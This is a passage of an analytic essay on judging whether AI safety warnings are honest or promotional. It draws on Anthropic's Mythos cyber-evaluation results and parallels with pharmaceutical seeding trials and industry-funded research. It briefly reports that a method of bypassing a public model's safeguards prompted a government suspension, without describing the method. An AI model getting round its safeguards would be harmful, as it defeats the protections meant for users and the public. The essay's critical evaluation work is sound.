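The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level exercises, each testing a single skill, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The institute saw "continued improvement" on single-skill exercises and "significant improvement"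 on multi-step attacks. These findings fit both Newport's reading of the benchmark and Anthropic's claim of a leap.

Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The institute also warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Because Mythos made only 10 attempts at the first simulation, its true success rate there could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

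In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation could easily be luck. Completing the second is better evidence of progress, because no model had done so before.

The software developer Simon Willison took the April results as support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). The results support it only indirectly, since breaking into a practice network differs from finding unknown flaws in real software.

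In a follow-up post of May 2026, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported on its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were both real and serious. If the checked cases are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, so the model's count was about 60% too high.

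Mozilla also fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier wrote that the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true", that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He was right about the patches, since developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. But a low repair rate doesn't show that the flaws are imaginary. Anthropic explained that most reports were less than 90 days old, that some fixes appear without an announcement, and that volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed,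 some of whom had asked it to slow down.

Schneier is right that outsiders need details to compare how well Mythos and other models find flaws. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and claims that Mythos is better only at exploiting flaws and at finding the most sophisticated ones. The institute's results on carrying out whole attacks contradict the view that smaller models were just as capable.

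### The release two months later

*Behold Mythos!* reported that in early June Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5, and a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a routine of "scare, hype, release" and noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warning. He also pointed out that three authors of the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had gone on to Anthropic.

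The shared authors are weak evidence that the warnings were marketing, because people sincerely worried about releasing models would also have warned both times. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models as capable as Mythos Preview once it had better safeguards.

The timing is more awkward for the company. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that Anthropic had not yet built the "highly robust safeguards" such a release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. By 12 June, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic may have settled for cruder safeguards than it wanted, since it admitted that many users found Fable's too broad. Even so, readers of the 2 June post would not have guessed that the release was days away.

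On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both new models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find.

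Anthropic stressed the danger in April, when a warning could bring it attention, and played it down in June, when it was losing customers because of the danger. Both statements can be true, because the first was about a model without safeguards and the second about what one method had got out of a model with them. But Anthropic had checked the June claim itself, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

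In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to critics of the company's messaging. In a passage that Willison quotes, he blamed the public's poor opinion of AI on long-standing distrust of companies and governments, not on warnings from AI leaders. He wrote that the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. This responds to people who think Anthropic frightens the public, but not to those who think it exaggerated what Mythos could do.

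### Telling a warning from an advertisement

*Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading every model release as advertising aimed at customers and investors, while accepting that this doesn't make all of it false. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't help a critic tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one. That requires evidence that is more likely in one case than in the other.

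Suppose a company is as likely to be exaggerating a warning as not. The warning would make headlines either way, so the headlines don't change the odds from 1 to 1. If 60% of exaggerating companies would brief journalists before researchers, but only 20% of honest ones would, then seeing the company do this raises the odds of exaggeration to 3 to 1. If a government laboratory then confirms the claim, which happens to 80% of honest warnings and 20% of exaggerated ones, the odds fall to 3 to 4, slightly in the company's favour. These numbers are invented, but outside replication usually deserves more weight than publicity.

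Replication supports Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out multi-step attacks. There was little to replicate for GPT-2, because OpenAI's warning was mostly about what people might do with the model.

A warning is also more credible if issuing it costs the company money. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to the general public and gave away credits, although credits cost it less than their face value. It also published the price participants would pay when the credits ran out, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Giving a product to influential users in the hope that they will keep using it resembles a seeding trial, except that Anthropic was open about the price. By May it was also selling Claude Security, a tool that uses its public models to scan customers' code for flaws. The June shutdown was expensive too, but the government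 imposed it, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic meant its warning.

A company that makes specific claims can be proved wrong. For flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious, but it stops Anthropic from inventing the finding afterwards. Anthropic also predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities fits this prediction, but OpenAI is only one company, and the deadline is June 2027.

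Both companies also published unflattering results. OpenAI described GPT-2's blunders, and Anthropic reported that more than a third of the flaws Mythos had rated as serious turned out not to be serious flaws. A company interested only in looking powerful would have left these out. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's warning was largely accurate and also very good publicity. The charge that Anthropic had invented a leap in ability looks wrong, at least for multi-step attacks.

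If a critic calls low danger scores reassurance and high ones hype, no result could prove the critic wrong. The critic needs evidence that the test distorted the score, such as weak elicitation, which lowers it, or easy targets, which raise it. The institute's test had some of both problems. Its networks had no defenders, which made them easier to attack, but Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the test may have understated what it could do.

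False reassurances and false alarms also cause different harm. A hospital that believes a false reassurance may leave its records open to attack. One that believes a false alarm about hacking will probably install updates sooner and keep better logs. Anthropic and the institute both advised these steps, and they are worth taking anyway. False alarms do more harm when they lead governments to restrict useful models, or when people hear so many that they ignore a true one.

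## What warning signs can and cannot show

The 600 doctors in ADVANTAGE and the acknowledgements in the glyphosate review look suspicious today partly because people later learned the reasons for them from Merck's and Monsanto's own emails. A reader who has only the published study doesn't know how often the same features appear in studies that weren't meant to promote anything. To find out, someone has to check a large sample of studies for these features and count how often they wrongly suggest marketing.

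### A search for marketing in 194 drug trials

*Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design* (Barbour, Burch and colleagues, 2016) examined 194 drug trials that six leading general medical journals published in 2011.

The team first discussed 24 trials that at least one member already suspected, and agreed on six features to look for. Three were heavy involvement by the manufacturer in the design, in the analysis and in the reporting. The other three were recruiting a few patients from each of many sites when fewer sites would have been enough, an abstract that left out clinically relevant findings, and conclusions that relied on secondary results or on *surrogate* measures, such as a blood test that stands in for an illness.

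Six raters, a mix of clinical researchers and journal editors, then read the trial reports and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each looked like a marketing trial. They had no fixed rule for weighing the six features. A trial counted as suspected if four or more raters said yes, and the team met to discuss the unclear cases. The team classed 41 trials (21%) as suspected, 14 (7%) as possible and 139 (72%) as unsuspected. Eight other people, who knew neither the ratings nor the purpose of the study, helped extract the details of each trial.

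| | Suspected trials | Unsuspected trials |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer paid for the trial | 100% | 37% |
| Manufacturer involved in design | 83% | 19% |
| Manufacturer involved in analysis | 85% | 15% |
| Manufacturer involved in reporting | 81% | 15% |
| Median number of sites | 171 | 13 |
| Median patients per site | 9 | 37 |
| Median months of recruitment | 19 | 32 |
| Wording that might encourage use in other kinds of patient | 59% | 37% |
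| Clinicians did not know who got which treatment | 83% | 53% |
| Abstract reported safety results | 83% | 54% |

As Barbour and colleagues acknowledge, the large differences in company involvement and number of sites are partly circular, because the raters looked for these features when deciding which trials to suspect.

The differences the raters weren't looking for are more informative, and several favour the suspected trials. These trials recruited patients faster, which is an innocent reason for using many sites. They more often kept clinicians from knowing who got which treatment, and they reported safety more fully. They used surrogate measures as the main outcome somewhat more often (42% against 30%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. A reader who checked only for sloppy methods would have passed most of the suspected trials, as *Annals* did with ADVANTAGE.

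### How often a flag would be right

Barbour and colleagues also tried *cluster analysis*, in which a program compares trials on all their recorded features and groups the similar ones together. The program did not know how the raters had judged each trial. When asked for two groups, it produced these:

| | Suspected | Possible | Unsuspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 | 4 | 106 | 115 |
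| Second group | 36 | 10 | 33 | 79 |

Treating membership of the second group as a red flag would have caught 36 of the 41 suspected trials (88%), but also 33 of the 139 unsuspected ones (24%). The raters suspected only 46% of the 79 flagged trials.

Checking only who funded each trial would have worked nearly as well as checking all the features together. The manufacturer had paid for 106 of the trials, including all 41 suspected ones, so a reader who flagged every manufacturer-funded trial would have been right 39% of the time and missed none.

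The flag would do worse in a collection with fewer promotional studies. Imagine 1,000 studies of which 50, or 5%, are promotional, and suppose the flag catches the same proportions as before. It catches 44 of the 50. It also catches 24% of the other 950, which is about 226 studies. The share of flagged studies that are promotional is then

0.88 × 0.05 / (0.88 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.95) ≈ 16%.

About five in six of the flagged studies would not be promotional. If half of the 1,000 studies were promotional, the same flag would be right 79% of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion for AI safety reports. Two people can therefore agree on every feature of a report and still disagree about whether it is promotional, if one of them started out much more suspicious of the industry.

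The absence of the flag gives little assurance that a study is innocent. In the 5% example, only 6 of the 730 unflagged studies would be promotional, but this calculation relies on raters who worked from the main published report. If a marketing department planned a trial and the report gave no sign of it, the trial would have had few of the features and the raters would also have answered "no". The calculation would then count the trial as a success for the flag.

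The program also found no natural division of the trials into two kinds. The two groups scored 0.28 on a standard measure of how well groups hold together, below the minimum of 0.5 that Barbour and colleagues had wanted, and using three, four or five groups didn't help. They concluded that each suspected trial had its own combination of features, which an average reader would find hard to spot.

### Suspicion is not proof

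Barbour and colleagues had no internal company documents, so their figures show how well visible features predict the suspicions of six experts, not how well they predict an intention to sell. One of the six, Joseph Ross, had helped to analyse the internal documents on both ADVANTAGE and STEPS. He knew better than most what a seeding trial looks like, but that may have made him quicker to see one. The team acknowledges that knowing about such cases could have biased its judgment.

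The raters also knew which journal had published each trial. Two of them had ties to journals in the sample, *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, and did not rate those journals' trials. The other raters suspected none of the 19 trials in these two journals, but 39 of the 150 in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This may only be because *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* publish fewer company trials.

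Editors at all four journals that had published suspected trials replied to the team. They did not agree that marketing had played a key part in any of the trials, citing the importance and novelty of the research. None would share the peer reviewers' comments. The editors' view is better evidence of whether the trials were worth publishing than of why the companies ran them, as the editors of *Annals* learned from ADVANTAGE. The suspected trials' authors added little evidence, since only 18% of them answered a survey.

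Barbour and colleagues offer a good argument against treating persuasion as a fault. Earlier trials had already convinced the researchers behind ISIS-2 that streptokinase worked in heart attack patients. They still ran the large placebo-controlled trial because it was the most effective way to change what doctors did. A board that rejected every study of a settled question would have stopped it. That would have spared some patients a placebo the researchers believed was worse than the drug, but many doctors might have gone on withholding a useful treatment.

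### Matheson's reanalysis

Matheson used the team's data on the 68 trials that manufacturers had fully funded. The company took part in the design of 82% of them, the analysis of 83% and the reporting of 76%. Company employees co-authored 88%, and professional writers worked on 69%. The median trial had 111 sites and 9 patients per site. Matheson concludes that designs suited to seeding are common in company trials, not only in the few that people call seeding trials.

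The median of 9 patients per site is the same as among the trials the raters suspected, so the number of patients per site may do little to distinguish one company trial from another. It mostly identifies company-run trials, which the funding statement already does.

Matheson also found 70 industry-financed articles that listed both academics and company employees as authors, and all 70 had an academic as lead author. This supports Matheson's complaint that companies present their own projects as academic ones. But because all 70 articles have an academic lead author, having one can't help a reader decide which of them to distrust.

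Well-known signs can also lose their value. Many journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should include. Matheson notes that advocates for the companies' professional writers now cite compliance with CONSORT as evidence that the writers' articles are valid. A sponsor can make an article look more trustworthy by satisfying such a checklist, without changing the study. Matheson says that in many cases readers can't spot marketing.

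### Clues for ethics boards

In *Seeding Trials*, Sox and Rennie suggest clues that a proposed trial may be marketing, for use by the boards that must approve it before it has results. The clues are that everyone knows who is taking which drug, there is no control group, the trial enrols far more patients than the question warrants, the study is short but the disease is long-lasting, and regulators have already approved the drug. They warn that none of these is "highly specific", meaning that innocent trials often have them too, and advise boards to ask questions when a trial has several.

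STEPS matches at least four of these clues, but ADVANTAGE matches only two, its large size and short duration. The list works better on STEPS, which had the weaker design and which one ethics board rejected without using the list.

Counting warning signs is reasonable only if they are fairly independent of each other. Suppose 5% of studies are promotional, and a reader finds three signs in a study, each three times as common in promotional studies as in others. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds that the study is promotional by 27, which raises the probability to 59%. If all three have the same cause, they count as one sign and the probability is only 14%. A company co-author, a company statistician and a professional writer often appear together because the company ran the trial. A redundant research question and a plan to track doctors' prescriptions come from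 separate decisions, so finding both is much stronger evidence.

### How sponsorship relates to conclusions

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to support a conclusion.

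Some of this difference could be innocent, because a company that drops its weak drugs early will test mostly good ones in large trials. But Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. Better drugs wouldn't explain that mismatch. Comparing an article's conclusion with its main result is therefore one of the more useful checks, and it requires no inside information.

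The usual bias checklists did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies scored about as well as others on most items and better on blinding, much like the trials that Barbour's raters suspected.

A ratio that sounds large can be a poor warning sign, as more recent trials show. Siena and colleagues' *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. That is a difference of 12 percentage points. The *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a favourable result in the two groups, is 2.9, and may be misread as nearly three times as many favourable results. Favourable results were common in both groups, perhaps partly because doctors cite successful trials more.

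The association can be far stronger for review articles. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 39 that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After controlling for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high for reviews with industry-linked authors. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even its lower end is very high.

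Tobacco was an extreme case, and AI companies may not have the same influence on the people they fund. The contrast with drug trials still makes sense, because a reviewer who already knows the results has more freedom than a trial's investigators, as the glyphosate review showed. Readers should probably worry more about funding when a document is a summary or an overall judgment than when it reports a single, well-specified test. Even so, ten of the 39 reassuring reviews had no known tie to the tobacco industry.

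### What researchers have measured for AI and online platforms

Research on AI and social media has mostly measured who has ties to industry, what they study and how much detail they report. It provides less evidence on whether industry-funded studies reach more favourable conclusions.

*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* is a partial exception. It compares studies of software that detects fractures in medical images. In the four industry-funded studies with usable figures, the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 other studies. But it correctly cleared only 86% of patients without a fracture, compared with 90% in the other studies. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both measures. The funded studies may have used software set to flag fractures more readily. On this evidence, they did not make the products look better overall.

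Company ties are becoming too common to be a warning sign on their own. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that more than a third of papers on language-processing software in 2024 had at least one author from industry.

Disclosure statements do not reliably reveal those ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding from, collaboration with or employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half of the papers (49%) had a tie recent enough for the journal's rules to cover it, but only 20% disclosed any tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

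This definition of a tie is broad, since one author's earlier project with a Microsoft employee would count even if the new paper was about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether the tied papers had findings more favourable to the companies. They found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This could be because companies steer researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or because they fund people who were already interested in it.

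*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared AI safety research by five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice and finance. Commercial motives can't explain much of the neglect if academics share it, although Strauss and colleagues point out that academics lack the companies' data on how people use the products.

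The standard of proof can also favour a product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05, in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Research on the 2020 US election, in which Meta collaborated, used a stricter standard. In that research, leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers called the result not significant, though it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

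The correction was good practice, and two projects can have different standards without anyone planning it. A reader who finds benefits tested more leniently than harms should still ask how the results would change if the standards were swapped.

#### Detail and comparison scores

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact out of 3 for detail. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the outside studies came from searches for these subjects, while a developer's report scored zero for any subject it left out.

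The interviews in the same study are more direct evidence of motive. A person at a for-profit developer said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. There were only ten interviews, all anonymous, but they are the closest evidence in this literature to Merck's memos.

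*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published test results. For 98% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This suggests that a single score from anyone is less reliable than it looks, though some of the differences may be random, and the study does not establish that developers' scores were usually higher. Fewer than 1% of safety test results came from developers alone, a smaller share than for most other tests. But outsiders can rerun only the tests they have access to, which excludes some of the most sensitive ones in system cards.

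Comparisons with other models need particular care. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 reports on models that anyone can download. Twenty-two copied some or all of the other models' scores from elsewhere, and only eight retested the other models under one set-up. Copying is sometimes unavoidable because the other model isn't available to run, but one sentence is enough to identify the copied scores.

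*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows how a model's score can be inflated without any dishonesty. It covers models that turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Their scores depend on how the tester words the instruction, and most published scores were above the median for the wordings that the researchers tried. A developer might report the score from the wording that worked best during development and never notice that the wording had raised it.

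Whether a paper admits its limitations is a weak sign of whether it came from a large company. According to *What Limits Us?* (2026), 57% of language-processing papers from large companies admitted that their scope was limited, compared with 64% of other papers. Large-company papers were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as other papers to leave out this admission (43% against 36%).

### Six signs and the documents that would settle them

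Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used company documents and court testimony to show that British American Tobacco had written two reports that an advertising association published and a marketing professor edited. The reports concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking.

The second case is the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to secondhand smoke. According to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds started the study and kept substantial control of it, as part of an industry plan to block a US workplace smoking standard. They were replying to a critic, so this is one side of a dispute. They say the published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't. If the air in an unrestricted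 office had 10 units of smoke and the air in a restricted one had 1, the average would be 5.5, which would make the unrestricted office look much safer than it was.

AI has a milder version of the division of labour in Davis's case. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind pays outside testers and lets them choose their methods, but its own staff then rate how serious the problems are and write the reports. Readers get the testers' findings only through the company, although this isn't ghostwriting, because nobody hides who wrote the text.

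| Sign | Documented case | AI counterpart | Innocent explanation | Document that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question:** the answer was largely predictable | ADVANTAGE, which overlapped with other Vioxx trials | Testing for dangers that the developer expects its model to pass | Someone needs to confirm the expectation | The proposal for the study, and the list of tests considered and dropped |
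| **Design:** the study could hardly produce bad news | STEPS, which had no control group | Weak elicitation, such as one attempt per task | Little time or money | A dated test plan, with records of earlier trial runs |
| **Comparison:** the product looks good against a convenient alternative | The 16 Cities Study, by its critics' account | Testing a new model on questions chosen because the old one failed them | Old failures are a sensible place to look for progress | Raw results for every model under the same conditions |
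| **Authorship:** the people with standing did not write the text | The glyphosate review | Outsiders test, and company staff write up the results | Staff know the system and can protect dangerous details | Successive drafts, and the testers' own notes |
| **Publication terms:** the company controls what readers see | HireVue's audit, which readers had to promise not to share | Redactions that the evaluator may not mention | Trade secrets or security | The contract, and a list of what the company removed |
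| **Timing:** the study follows the sales calendar | ADVANTAGE, whose announcement Merck planned for Vioxx's approval | A reassuring summary on launch day, with caveats added later | The caveats came from work that was still going on | The launch plan, and dated drafts of the summary |

Most of these documents are private, so readers will usually have to act without them, though they can still ask to see them. A developer may have good reasons not to publish raw results about biological weapons, but it has fewer reasons not to say when it set its thresholds.

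An omission deserves more attention when the developer could have avoided it with little time or money. Retesting a rival's model may be expensive or impossible, so not doing it proves little. Marking copied scores, giving the number of attempts and quoting an auditor's main caveat take almost no time or money, so a shortage of either is a less plausible excuse for leaving them out. Still, one omission is not enough to rule out carelessness.

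### Questions for a new AI safety report

A reader with a new report and an hour to spare could ask these questions, in this order:

1. What exactly does the report claim, and about which product or model?
2. What result would have counted as bad news, and did the developer decide that before testing?
3. How hard did the testers try, how many times, and what did they compare the result with?
4. Who chose the tests, who wrote the conclusions, and who could remove material?
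5. What could the developer have included at little cost but didn't?
6. Who benefits from the impression the report gives, and does any document show why the developer ran the tests?

The first three are about whether the evidence supports the claim, which matters whatever the motive. For example, if the developer reports no failures, a reader can use the rule of three to estimate how many it could have missed. Motive comes last because it is the hardest to establish and a reader who starts with it will tend to see signs of it everywhere.

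Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), an account of how the company manages the risks of its AI, is a good report to try them on. On the first question, it describes content policies that are "designed to prevent potentially harmful outputs" and a "comprehensive approach" to stress-testing. These are claims about Google's aims and methods, and the first would be true even if the policies often failed.

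A reader can't answer the second and third questions from statements like these, and would have to follow them to the results for a particular Gemini model and look for thresholds, numbers of attempts and human scores. Those who can't judge the testing themselves could consult an outside rating, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which praises Anthropic for "strong elicitation" and OpenAI for "strong external testing". The institute campaigns about the dangers of AI, so its praise is more persuasive than a company's own, but the index rates a developer's general practice and doesn't show whether a particular test was sound.

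On the fourth question, Google writes that it developed its protections with "internal and external experts", which could mean anything from one meeting to a veto. The arrangement at Google DeepMind described in 2025 gives some reason for caution, because outsiders chose how to test but company staff judged how serious the problems were. If that is still the practice, the most useful small addition to look for under the fifth question is a sentence from the outside testers on whether they agreed with the staff's ratings.

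The first half of the sixth question is easy to answer. Google, like any company, benefits if customers and regulators believe it is responsible. That benefit is a marketing function, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted the tests. Google also has a better record of disclosure than most. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues, gave Google's release reports the highest average score for detail in a sample of 16 developers, though only 1.30 out of 3.

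A hospital choosing an AI system could reasonably use Google's statements to ask the company whether it had followed its own policies, but should not count them as evidence that a particular model is safe to use with patients.

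## Rules that countered promotional drug trials and captive auditors

Readers who suspect that a study is promotional can seldom prove it, so governments, courts and journals have tried to make such studies harder to run or less misleading. Some rules forbid promotional studies, but enforcing them requires showing that a study was promotional. Other rules take choices away from the company, such as which result to emphasise or which auditor to hire, and work the same way whatever the company intended. There is better evidence for the rules that remove choices.

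### Banning promotional studies

A 2010 EU law, Directive 2010/84/EU, introduced rules (Article 107m) for the safety studies that companies run after regulators approve a drug. The rules forbid a study if conducting it promotes the drug's use, and they allow companies to pay participating doctors only for their time and expenses.

The article should be easier to enforce because it doesn't mention the company's intentions. A regulator could object to the number of doctors or the size of their fees without finding a memo like Merck's. But the article covers only non-interventional studies, in which doctors prescribe as they normally would and the company collects the results. ADVANTAGE assigned patients to their drugs at random, and STEPS had doctors raise the dose in steps, so a ban worded like this would probably have missed both. It is also weaker for studies that companies start themselves,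 because regulators have to approve the plan in advance only for studies they ordered.

There is little public evidence that anyone has enforced the ban. Regulators may have privately persuaded some companies to drop or redesign their studies, but outsiders couldn't tell this apart from a ban that everybody ignores.

The United States has guidance instead. In 2003 the inspector general of the US health department called for special scrutiny of research on drugs already on the market, to make sure it was "not simply a pretext to generate prescriptions of a drug", as *Seeding Trials* reports. Under the guidance, payments to researchers should match the market rate for necessary work.

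A company that pays doctors to prescribe its drug may break US kickback law, but if the payments are presented as research fees, prosecutors would have to show that the research was a pretext. A company can nearly always point to a scientific question, as Merck did. Checking whether the fees match market rates doesn't help much either, because a doctor can receive a fair fee for work whose main purpose is to sell the drug. Parke-Davis's parent company pleaded guilty to promoting Neurontin for unapproved uses, not to running STEPS.

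Sox and Rennie suggest that ethics boards ask each sponsor, "Is this a seeding trial?" They think a company would hesitate to lie to a board with legal standing when old emails may resurface. Asking takes almost no effort and would put a false answer on record, but the deterrent depends on someone eventually reading the emails.

They also hoped that exposure alone might end seeding trials. It is hard to tell whether it did. The company trials that Matheson analysed, which typically had only nine patients per site, came out in 2011, three years after the exposure of ADVANTAGE. Many must have been in progress or being planned by 2008, so they don't show much about whether exposure worked.

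### Lawsuits as the main source of proof

Before Merck's files became public, Sox and Rennie knew of only one internal company document about seeding, which a 1994 article had quoted. Nearly all the proof of the purpose of ADVANTAGE, STEPS and the glyphosate review comes from lawsuits. Unlike a journal or an ethics board, a court can order a company to hand over its emails and make its executives answer questions under oath.

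Lawsuits are slow. The analysis of Merck's documents appeared nine years after ADVANTAGE began. The delay was about 15 years for STEPS and 17 for the glyphosate review. By then the participating doctors had long since formed their prescribing habits, and regulators had been citing the review for years.

Lawyers are also most likely to sue when many people claim serious harm and the company can afford to pay. Suppose companies run 100 promotional trials, each of a different drug, and 10 of the drugs later turn out to be dangerous. If only dangerous drugs lead to large lawsuits, the public will see documents from at most 10 of the trials, all involving dangerous drugs. People might then conclude that drugs in promotional trials are usually dangerous, although 90 of the 100 were safe. The known cases therefore show that promotional trials exist and how companies run them, but not how common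 they are or how often the drugs tested do harm.

Companies can limit what lawsuits reveal by settling before trial on terms that keep documents private, or by asking a court to block their release, as Merck did. Staff can also be careful about what they write. One Merck employee suggested not calling ADVANTAGE a seeding study in internal documents. Whatever the employee meant, lawyers would find much less if everyone at a company followed such advice. The fear of lawsuits may also make companies behave better, but nobody has measured this, and it would be difficult to tell better behaviour from companies writing less down.

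### Disclosing authors, payments and data

Medical journals' authorship rules are meant to prevent ghostwriting and guest authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidelines many journals follow, says an author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or revise the article, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it.

A company can satisfy these rules while keeping control of the article. An academic who gave some advice on the design and revised the company's draft may qualify as an author, and the journal may accept only acknowledging the professional who wrote the draft. Bayer defended the glyphosate review similarly, arguing that Monsanto's help fell short of authorship. Matheson accepts that the committee's guidelines have made company articles more transparent, but finds that they still permit marketing.

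Financial disclosure has a different weakness, which is that it can reveal researchers' ties to industry without removing them. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Only one of the 30 trials published before 2000 disclosed financial ties between its researchers and industry. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 18 had a disclosure section, and in all 18 at least one author had consulted for industry.

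Disclosure had revealed how common these ties were, but it couldn't help a reader decide which of the 18 trials to distrust, because all of them carried the same warning. Readers can't work out from a disclosure how far to discount a result, and most would struggle to say whether a consulting fee should make them 5% or 50% more sceptical. Authors also leave ties out, as the research on social media papers showed.

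Since 2014 a US government website has listed what drug companies pay individual doctors. If the site had existed in 1999, a patient in the ADVANTAGE trial could have looked up their doctor's research fees, but would not have learned there that Merck's sales staff had nominated the doctor.

Access to data goes further because it lets outsiders redo the analysis. Matheson wants journals to refuse any company trial unless the company publishes the trial's plan and gives researchers prompt access to individual patient records. With those records, an independent cardiologist could have counted the disputed deaths in ADVANTAGE in 2003 without waiting for a lawsuit. But access can't fix a biased design, such as one that gives the rival drug at too low a dose.

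Matheson also proposes a checklist on which the company and the lead author would state, over their signatures, who started the research and what commercial purpose it served, such as giving doctors practical experience of the product. The journal would publish the answers along with the number of reprints it had sold, and could retract the article if the answers proved false. This would have put Merck in a difficult position, because its award memo named such a purpose.

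Journals would have to impose the checklist on companies whose trials and reprint orders bring them money, and Matheson doubts that many will. Matheson suggests a stricter voluntary standard with its own logo, so that careful journals could gain a reputation for strictness. There is no good evidence yet on whether these measures would make published results more accurate.

### Registering trials before they start

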